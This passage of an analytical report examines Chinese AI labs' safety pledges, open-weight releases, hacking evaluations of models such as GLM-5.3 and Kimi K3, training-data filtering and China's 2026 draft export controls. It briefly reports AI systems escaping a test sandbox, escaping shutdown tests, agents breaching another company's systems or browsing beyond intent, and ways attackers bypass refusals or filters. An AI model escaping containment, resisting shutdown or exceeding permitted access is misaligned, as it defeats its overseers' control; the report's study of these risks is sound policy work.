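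Three panel members, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Zeng Yi, had signed dialogue statements. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so it isn't possible to tell how they rated Zhipu, whose leaders had signed some of the same statements. The reviewers found Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers, and it was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. They mainly criticized it for deferring to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

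Mistral, a French company, also signed in Seoul and has not published a framework. The institute gave it the lowest score of all and urged it to publish one. A framework doesn't guarantee restraint. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. But outsiders can at least see when a company changes a limit it has published.

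The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grade doesn't reflect GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3. The grade also predates the release guidance that three Zhipu employees wrote with colleagues at Concordia AI. That guidance is the closest thing Zhipu has to a framework, but it advises open-weight developers in general and doesn't bind Zhipu.

### How GLM-5.2 handled dangerous requests

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which cites a TechCrunch report, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it.

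CAISI's results were less one-sided. Its testers gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known trick for getting past refusals. But it refused none of their ten tasks in developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse people who announce a criminal purpose but do much the same work for someone who presents it as a technical exercise. SaferAI's hacking tasks were probably closer to technical exercises. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but far more than American ones.

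CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so the refusals it saw came from the model, not from a filter on Zhipu's website. Zhipu had therefore done some safety training, which any user can undo. CAISI left this training intact, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

These results are hard to judge because Zhipu hasn't published a framework with thresholds. They show that GLM-5.2 helps with hacking, but not whether it helps more than Zhipu considers tolerable. Zhipu didn't answer TechCrunch's questions.

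The same willingness to help was useful to at least one defender. After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's systems, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models blocked the work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. They disagree mostly about speed. If defenders could patch their systems as quickly as attackers find new flaws, a model available to both would do much less harm.

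### The two-week delay for GLM-5.3

Zhipu was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that only selected security partners had access during that time, in controlled environments. Ding and Anderson report that Zhipu also carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities before releasing the weights.

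GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from post-training, in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu calls the hacking ability "emergent" and writes that it "developed faster than we expected". Yet Axios reports that the company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. Zhipu should therefore have expected the ability to improve, though the speed may have been a surprise.

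The scores below come from Zhipu's model card. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

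GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym means little because it is less than one point in a single run. The model improved more at building exploits, solving more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as its predecessor, but only about half as many as the two closed models. None of these tests shows whether GLM-5.3 crosses the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, which applies only to seriously damaging attacks that an AI system carries out by itself.

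Zhipu presented the release as a benefit to defenders, arguing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and launched a website listing flaws its models had found. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* gives Zhipu's total as 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high. The difference matters because a medium flaw often isn't urgent. On either count, two weeks isn't long for the volunteers who maintain much open-source software to write fixes, let alone for hospitals and factories to install them.

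Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after the announcement that open-weight models with such skills would probably make the threat much worse. He was criticising a competitor, and his own company's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests the alarm may be exaggerated, citing government tests in which another open-weight model, Kimi K3, never achieved the most serious kind of exploit. Those tests are limited evidence about how dangerous GLM-5.3 is, because by Zhipu's own figures it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench against Kimi K3's 32.2.

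The delay resembles what the London signatories had recommended in April and the staged release in the Concordia guidance. But both assume that a developer might find a reason not to publish. Zhipu announced the length of the delay at the start, which suggests that it had already decided to publish and used the two weeks to prepare. Its model card gives no results from the safety review, so outsiders can't tell what finding, if any, would have changed the plan.

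The card doesn't report any tests for self-copying or deception either. Zhipu's published precautions all addressed misuse by people. Zhipu acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after release, and Hugging Face later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

### StepFun and ByteDance

Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025. StepFun has released open models, so it mostly can't do the monitoring the statement calls for. Zhu's signature is weak evidence of how the company handles risk, because StepFun isn't among the first signatories of the Seoul or the Chinese commitments and the Future of Life Institute didn't grade it.

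ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, signed the Beijing red lines, and its cloud company, Volcano Engine, signed the Chinese industry commitments nine months later. Unlike Zhipu and StepFun, ByteDance keeps Doubao closed, so it still has the means of control envisaged in the statements, though that doesn't prove it uses them well.

Li's signature probably doesn't explain ByteDance's closed models. Cheung and Wang treat the company's policy as a sign that Chinese technology leaders disagree about open weights, and don't connect it with safety. A company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason not to give it away. Li runs research, so he may have little say in how the company sells its products. IDAIS lists his job and his fellowships in three scientific societies, which suggests he signed more as a scientist giving his professional opinion than as an executive announcing company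 policy.

### What a signature commits a company to

A signature doesn't bind the signatory's employer, but it matters more if the signatory can change what the company does. As Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng could have made the Beijing red lines a condition of every Zhipu release. Li Hang would have had to persuade others at ByteDance. But the Beijing statement sets no deadline for Zhang to act and doesn't call for him to publish evidence of whether he had.

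The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they name the company, describe a document and give a deadline. But they set no penalty for missing the deadline, and Zhipu went on to list its shares and release stronger models without publishing the framework. A corporate promise therefore has only a modest advantage over a personal one. Outsiders can establish that Zhipu didn't keep it, and the promise would still stand if Zhang left.

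| Company | Leader's signature | Among the first to make a company promise | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Zhang Peng, Beijing; Tang Jie, Venice | Seoul and Chinese commitments | Closed flagship in 2024, then open |
| StepFun | Zhu Yibo, Shanghai | Neither | Has released open models |
| ByteDance | Li Hang, Beijing | Chinese commitments, through Volcano Engine | Closed |

A leader's signature doesn't predict whether the company publishes its weights. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but Zhipu is good evidence because it changed its approach to publishing weights while its leaders' signatures stayed the same.

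Signing might instead predict how carefully a company releases a model. The delay for GLM-5.3 is the best evidence for that, but the signatures were about two years old by then, and two more recent developments could also explain the delay. The model had become much better at hacking, and by early July the Ministry of Commerce had called in Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Ding and Anderson also describe later precautions at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, whose leaders are not on the first four lists of signatories.

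Tang Jie may see no conflict between his signature and his company's releases. Cheung and Wang report that in January 2026 he thought the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all. If he still believes that, he may regard the red lines as a warning about stronger systems than his own. That view is harder to defend when it comes to hacking, because Tang advertised GLM-5.3 as "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

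## Firms whose leaders are not among the signatories: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent

No leader of Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent signed any of the first four dialogue statements. It is less certain whether any of them signed the London statement. Tsinghua University's account of the meeting names only the four founders and describes the people who drafted and signed the text as scientists and governance experts. An executive from one of these companies is therefore unlikely to be among them, but can't be ruled out, since a company representative can also be a scientist, as ByteDance's Li Hang was. DeepSeek joined the Chinese industry's own commitments of December 2024, which include a loosely worded line about "appropriate" measures for open source.

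A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement, because someone who never attended a meeting had nothing to sign. A rough comparison with Zhipu, whose leader did sign, also does not suggest that signing made a company more careful. By November 2026, Moonshot and Tencent had removed hacking material from the training of their newest models, whereas Zhipu had let GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities.

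### Kimi K3 and its eleven days as a closed model

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2. Within a day it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for frontend coding, which The Wire China calls a first for a Chinese model. At launch, people could use K3 only through Moonshot's service. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported the company's plan to publish the weights on 27 July, and Moonshot published them that day.

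K3 was a closed model for eleven days. Moonshot had fixed the date of the open release at the start, as Zhipu would do with GLM-5.3 a month later, so the delay only resembled the staged release that the Concordia guidance recommends. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI, a competitor of Moonshot, wrote on 17 July that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. Cheung and Wang quote his remark as an example of a common puzzlement about Chinese policy.

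Moonshot can still earn money from K3 after publishing its weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company can keep selling access and subscriptions after other companies begin hosting the model. Moonshot charged about $12 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), close to the price of Anthropic's mid-range models. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes the licence for the weights as restrictive, and Webster notes that Moonshot has sought a share of the revenue of outside companies that run its models.

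At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, so most users will rent access to it from a hosting company. These companies can be identified, so Moonshot could in principle use its licence to make them keep filters in place or report abuse. The licence would not stop a criminal group that rents machines and runs the model privately. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot also published parts of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale. Anyone who downloads K3 can therefore also get some of the software needed to run it as an agent.

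### The British and American evaluation

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights appeared. They tested only its hacking skills, not self-copying or deception. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their usual tests.

The first test, ExploitBench, covers 41 flaws discovered since 2023 in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a flaw and sees how far it can get towards exploiting it. The lowest levels involve reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. At the highest level, the model can run any code on the target, effectively hijacking it. K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

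The second test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws on which the model reached the top rung | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

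TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the gap on the network is wider than the difference in step counts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. K3's overall cyber rating is less certain than the other models' because the testers based it on ExploitBench alone.

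K3's single complete attack matters for the Beijing red line on cyberattacks because one success in ten is enough to show an ability. But the testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems when someone directs it to and has already given it access to the network. The simulated network was deliberately built with a path through it and had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. K3 comes uncomfortably close to the red line if the line is read strictly, but the test doesn't show that it could seriously damage a company that was defending itself.

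The testers report no case in which K3's safeguards stopped it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. Open weights can't explain this, because the testers were using a hosted model. Moonshot could have put a filter in front of its own service, as American companies do. Releasing the weights removes that option only for the copies other people run.

For the comparison with American models, the testers switched off those models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, but the versions on sale have the safeguards on. A criminal who wants help can therefore use a stronger American model, which will often refuse, or the weaker Chinese model, which won't.

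It is unclear why K3 does so much better on a coding leaderboard than in an attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, may be the reason. A few days before the assessment, Clark (2026) discussed earlier results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in *Import AI 465* and wrote that open-weight models can look very strong but still generalise less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but AISI's data fit his view, since open-weight models trailed by more on the long network attack than on short tasks.

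Later in the year, the American firm Frontier Security said K3 had escaped a test environment developed by the UK institute and reached information outside it, according to Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. Ding and Anderson add, however, that K3 did not try to breach other companies' websites.

### What DeepSeek has disclosed

In their paper on R1, which Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that people could trick the model into producing dangerous instructions, that its reasoning made such instructions more workable, and that further training could undo a public model's safeguards. They rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They rated it much higher when DeepSeek's separate risk-control system screened the conversation.

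That second rating applies to DeepSeek's service. Someone who downloads R1 gets the version rated moderate and has to build any screening themselves. DeepSeek had published the weights eight months before the paper came out, so readers of the warning about fine-tuning could do little about it except be careful with their own copies. The warnings are also about misuse, not loss of control.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has defended openness mostly on other grounds. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary lead, and that publishing work attracts talented people and earns a company respect. In May 2026, according to Cheung and Wang, he told investors that China has only 5% of America's computing power and is therefore two years behind. He also thought that Chinese chips were quickly eroding Nvidia's software advantage,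 although it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. Cheung and Wang connect this to open weights, because chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model whose weights they hold.

If Liang believes his models are two years behind, he may also think they are too weak to need holding back. AISI's hacking results give that view some support. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for hacking even then.

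Attackers don't need the best model. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The hackers may have chosen it partly for its price, since AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack with V4-Pro at little more than a dollar.

CrowdStrike's finding is evidence that people misused DeepSeek's models, and it doesn't show whether the models would act against their operators. How much open release contributed depends on whether the hackers ran their own copies or used DeepSeek's online service, since a closed model offered online would have had the same problem. The number of countries doesn't measure how much damage the hackers did or show how much of the work they could have done without AI.

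### Alibaba's changes of course

Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models, but it has changed its mind more than once about the strongest ones.

| Model | Weights | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Max | Withheld | Income from paid access |
| Strongest version of Qwen 3.6 | Withheld | Income from paid access and cloud services |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Published | A share of hosting companies' revenue made it affordable |
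| New flagship, autumn 2026 | Withheld | Unclear: commerce, hacking risk or the coming export rules |

The first three decisions look commercial. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports from January 2026 of a dispute inside Alibaba between technical staff, who wanted to publish all the weights, and managers, who cared more about revenue from paid access. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business.

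Webster also thinks Alibaba most likely kept its best Qwen 3.6 model closed for business reasons. Alibaba is a very large cloud provider, so it has the computers to serve many customers itself and can sell them other services. A start-up such as Moonshot has much less to gain from keeping its customers to itself. Alibaba resumed publishing weights with Qwen 3.8 and copied Moonshot's idea of asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

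The autumn decision is harder to interpret. Ding and Anderson report it alongside Chinese developers' efforts to reduce their models' offensive hacking skills after the Ministry of Commerce published draft export controls. They write that recent Alibaba models also have weaker offensive skills and stronger defensive ones. The timing suggests that security was part of the reason. Since Alibaba had already found a way to earn money from published weights, the commercial case for keeping the new model closed was probably weaker than it had been for Qwen 3.6.

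Yet Alibaba had withheld its strongest model twice before, when no such rules were under consideration, so its managers may have won the argument again. Alibaba may also expect the government to restrict the export of its best models and be waiting for the final rules, whatever it thinks of the danger. If it publishes the weights soon after the rules are settled, that would support this second explanation.

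A company's motive for closing a model doesn't change the immediate risk, but it does affect how long the protection is likely to last. Alibaba reversed its policy within a few months, between Qwen 3.6 and Qwen 3.8, and a company that closes a model to make money will open the next one when that is more profitable.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, about a week after the draft export rules came out, and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had removed material about hacking from mid-training, when a developer trains the model further on more carefully chosen text, and from reinforcement learning, when the model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for success. Moonshot kept the general programming material.

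The publication of the draft rules is unlikely to have prompted this work. Retraining a model of around three trillion parameters takes much longer than a week, so Moonshot must have decided on the change before the draft was published. It may have heard about the rules in advance, because the ministry had been talking to other developers since the summer, or it may have reacted to the government tests of K3 and the hacking incidents of the previous months.

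On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. A similar version that had kept the hacking material scored 90.5%, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports. K3.1 Pro therefore failed twice as much of the test, 19% compared with 9.5%. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these figures, and they aren't comparable with K3's 32% on ExploitBench, which is a different test.

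Even after the removal, K3.1 Pro beat its predecessor, so the release was still due to increase the hacking ability that people could download, though by less than it would have without the removal. Most of the skill measured by Moonshot's test seems to come with being good at programming, which is what customers pay for.

Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is firmer than anything in the Chinese industry commitments, but it rises as closed models improve. As long as Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger closed models, Moonshot can publish nearly anything it is able to build and stay within the limit. The Concordia guidance is stricter because it also takes into account how accessible the existing capability is. A capability that until now only vetted customers of an American company could use becomes far more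 dangerous when anyone can download it.

### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Sunil and Baptista) reports that the company limited the model's security training to defensive work, such as finding software flaws and helping to fix them. Tencent left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses. Its own specialists found no sign that Hy4 gave people more help in breaking into software, and judged that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier.

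Tencent released the model and promised to release the weights later, along with a report on its safety testing. If the report comes out before the weights, outsiders will be able to object while it can still make a difference. That would be an improvement on K3 and GLM-5.3, whose developers had announced the date in advance.

The task Tencent kept is useful for both defence and attack, because defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Hy4 should be worse at the attacker's next step, turning the flaw into a working attack. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, said in Hong Kong that month that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach the point where real harm is possible. He isn't among the known signatories, but his remark is close to what the London statement says.

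### What removing training material can achieve

Refusal training leaves a dangerous skill in the model, and fine-tuning can bring it back. If the model never acquired the skill, an attacker has to teach it. That takes suitable examples, computing power and people who know how to train a very large model. Few criminal groups have all of these, and someone working alone almost certainly doesn't.

The London signatories recommended filtering for biology and proposed delayed release for hacking. Moonshot and Tencent have applied filtering to hacking, where it should work less well because attack skills overlap so heavily with ordinary programming. Moonshot's scores fit that expectation. They are still useful because the signatories also asked developers to test how well filtering works on full-sized products, and developers rarely publish comparisons between two versions of a model this large.

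A determined group can get around the filter in several ways. It can retrain the model. Zhipu's gains with GLM-5.3 all came from later training, which suggests that retraining may achieve a lot. It can also leave the model unchanged and supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, since K3.1 Pro accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several technical manuals. Or it can use the original K3 instead.

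Removing cybersecurity material from training data also makes a model less useful to defenders. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* lists penetration testing among the subjects missing from Hy4's training, and security staff use it to find holes in their own systems. A filtered model might also have been less useful to Hugging Face than GLM-5.2 was after the attack on its systems. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but can't eliminate the risk. That seems fair for hacking, because filtering would delay less capable attackers, who are also the most likely to depend on a downloaded model.

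### No equivalent for loss of control

Reuters describes the restrictions on hacking as a way "to prevent loss-of-control risks". A model that is worse at breaking into systems would fail more often if it tried to get past the defences of a guarded server and leave. But the restrictions probably do very little to prevent the kind of copying seen in the Fudan experiments, because those systems used ordinary administrative skills on machines they already had access to, and Moonshot deliberately kept general programming ability in K3.1 Pro.

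Moonshot's and Tencent's statements about these models concern people misusing them. Neither company has announced a change meant to stop a model from copying itself, resisting shutdown or deceiving its operator. Tencent's promised safety report may yet cover such behaviour.

Filtering does little to prevent self-copying, but a developer could put a new model through the Shanghai laboratory's shutdown test, train it not to interfere with shutdowns, and publish the results from before and after, as Moonshot did for hacking. DeepSeek has an obvious reason to try this, because its V3 model escaped in half of the laboratory's runs. The training would be easier to undo than a filter, but it would protect the many operators who don't want to undo it, because loss of control, unlike misuse, can happen by accident.

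Of the four companies, Tencent has come closest, with a promise it made in October. Agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it did not intend, and researchers said agents linked to Tencent's cloud had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. According to Sunil and Baptista, Tencent said its own Hunyuan models were not responsible and it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised to tighten its control over agents' internet access and monitor them more closely. These are sensible precautions for agents on Tencent's own machines, but they won't apply to copies of Hy4 that other people download and run.

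## The 2026 draft export controls on advanced models

Moonshot and Tencent released their filtered models while the Chinese government was preparing export controls for the most advanced AI. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft on 16 October 2026. If they adopt it unchanged, a developer will need an export licence before publishing the weights of a very large model, but will get it more or less automatically. None of the earlier governance frameworks required such a licence.

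### Scholars' proposals for tiers

Legal scholars had been arguing for tiered governance, meaning rules that grow stricter with a model's capability or sensitivity. According to Cheung and Wang's summary, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels at the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed or be opened only within a strictly limited circle.

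Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, wants a negative list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or help them find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The weapons criterion is close to the Beijing red line on the same subject. The vulnerability criterion would cover far more models than Huang may have intended, because any good programming model can find flaws in software. Taken literally, this criterion would have stopped Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3 and probably Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.

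By late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by state television, was explaining the tiered approach to a general audience.

### The ministry's meetings with developers

The Ministry of Commerce was already talking to companies by then. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July, describes a month of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others about limiting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. Reuters relied on three anonymous sources, so the details are less certain than those in the later announcement. Two sources said the possible limits covered both closed and open models, and two said the limits might apply only to future models.

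Much of the discussion was about keeping technology and companies in China. According to one source, officials considered making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal proprietary AI technology, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders.

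The sources also said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos, Anthropic's closed model with exceptional hacking skills, against China. Limiting exports of Chinese models would not directly address that threat. But Washington had restricted foreign access to Mythos in June, which gave Beijing a recent example of a government treating a model as a national asset.

### What already applies

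The Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry propose adding 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export (商务部 2026, Announcement No. 48). Twenty-three of them concern AI, five biomedicine and twelve solar power. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six prohibitions and 17 restrictions among the AI entries in its analysis, *技术出口目录修订* (2026).

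These prohibitions and licences are only proposals, but a duty to register has applied since 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register with the ministry before it exports any technology on the draft list, and this includes exports already under way. The duty arises when:

- the company transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- it licenses technology in China for use abroad;
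- the technology's owner or actual controller changes to someone outside China;
- the ministry specifies some other situation.

Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. National Law Review (2026) describes registration as a filing, not an approval. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with an interim regime like this one, and suggests that the ministry is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

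It is unclear whether an open release counts as an export. A company that publishes weights under a public licence arguably authorises people abroad to use Chinese technology, which would require it to register. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk says may refer to open-sourcing.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro after registration had begun, which makes the release a test of the interim rule. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily (人民日报), welcomes it as the world's largest open model and doesn't mention registration. Moonshot may have registered the model without announcing it, but either way the interim rule did not prevent its release.

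The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. They had apparently not issued a final catalogue by 1 December, when *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a notice from the Korean law firm Yulchon, still described the list as a draft whose final scope depended on the comments.

One earlier revision took much longer than that. The ministry's notice of December 2022 gave the public until 28 January 2023 to comment, and the final catalogue appeared nearly 11 months later. The number of new entries fell from seven in the draft to four in the final version. Han Kun's *因时而变* (2024), another law firm's analysis, reports that the ministry also narrowed or clarified some entries on frontier technologies after hearing from industry. The ministry could narrow the AI thresholds in the same way. But the earlier revision mostly loosened controls, cutting the catalogue from 164 entries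 to 134, so it is an imperfect guide to one that tightens them.

### Three thresholds for large models

The main entry on large models covers their weights and other core technology, including source code, architecture, training methods and key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). It applies to any model that passes at least one of three thresholds.

| Measure | Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
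|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least 10²⁶ operations | None, on current estimates |
| Size | At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, Ernie 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 |
| World-leading capability | Global top ten in public evaluations at the time of export | Depends on the ranking |

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters active for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six. Many large Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only a small part of the network for each token. Judging from its name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters and activates 95 billion of them per token. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens (an invented but plausible figure), the total would be 6 × 95 billion × 35 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.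 That is a fifth of the threshold, and Alibaba would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach it.

ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs are at about this level, so for now the compute threshold covers no models and the controls apply mainly through the size threshold. The size threshold will soon cover more models, because Alibaba announced plans in September to develop models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

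A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. No Zhipu or DeepSeek model had reached 2 trillion parameters by October, yet GLM-5.3 was much better than Kimi K3 at building exploits, by Zhipu's own figures, and CrowdStrike had linked DeepSeek's model to real attacks. Developers could also avoid the paperwork by keeping a model to 1.9 trillion parameters.

The capability threshold could catch these smaller models, but it is very loosely worded. A model counts as world-leading if mainstream testing organisations or large industrial platforms, Chinese or foreign, rank it in the global top ten for overall performance, specialised skills, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or something else. The ministries don't name a ranking, and existing ones often disagree. A cheap model could need a licence solely because it is widely used. A model could also need one because it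 ranks among the ten safest in the world, even though the rule is meant to address safety risks.

### Data, agents and hacking tools

Other AI entries apply to models of any size, and two of them depend on the training data. Companies could not export a model that was trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category, and provides a service. They would need a licence to export a model trained on "important data". The cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

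Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a developer could export a model without the important-data licence if the important data was lawfully available to the public, or if it made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer met further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing it. For a model trained on 35 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 35 billion, several times the length of the English Wikipedia, so the further conditions matter more than the percentage. A developer that qualified would still need a licence if the model passed one of the size, compute or capability thresholds.

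The ministries would require export licences for AI agent technology that plans tasks, coordinates several agents, uses tools or makes strategic decisions above set levels of performance. They would ban the export of agents above those levels that were built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

The draft has separate entries for AI that attacks computer systems and AI that finds vulnerabilities in them. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a prohibition on AI that generates malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and can attack sensitive state systems. AI that helps people find vulnerabilities would need only a licence, presumably because defenders use it too. The classification of a general-purpose model with both skills would depend on how officials apply the thresholds.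 GLM-5.3 finds flaws very well but exploits them less reliably, so its classification could be contentious.

Akin's list of AI entries also includes voiceprint recognition, the translation of minority languages and the design of AI chips, but not self-copying, deception or resistance to shutdown. The entries on agents come closest, because an agent that is better at planning and using tools would also be better at copying itself. But for those entries, the ministries propose to measure how well an agent performs, not whether it stays within its instructions.

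### The ministry's two reasons

In its published answers to reporters, the Ministry of Commerce says that adding the AI technologies is meant to keep AI "safe and controllable" and to encourage open source, openness and sharing.

The spokesperson illustrates the need for control with AI that autonomously generates malicious code. If "non-state actors or malicious entities" (as translated by the state-run newspaper Global Times) acquired it, they could threaten the security of China and humanity. The ministry therefore wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The danger in this passage is mostly that the wrong people get the tool, although the tool does work autonomously.

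The ministry also uses 失控 (loss of control) twice in the same answers. In one place, it offers to work with other countries on the risks of AI proliferation and loss of control, which may well include runaway systems. In the other, it explains why it regulates AI, biomedicine and solar technology together, saying it wants to prevent "technology" from getting out of control or spreading improperly. Since solar technology can't act on its own, loss of control in that sentence almost certainly means the state losing control of the technology.

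Two provisions are meant to reconcile the two reasons. The controls would not apply to AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. For a new open release of a restricted technology, the ministry would grant an automatic licence, which is issued on filing without a case-by-case decision. The spokesperson called this 即报即出, roughly "file and export". Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), which defends the draft against foreign criticism, translates the phrase as "immediate approval upon filing".

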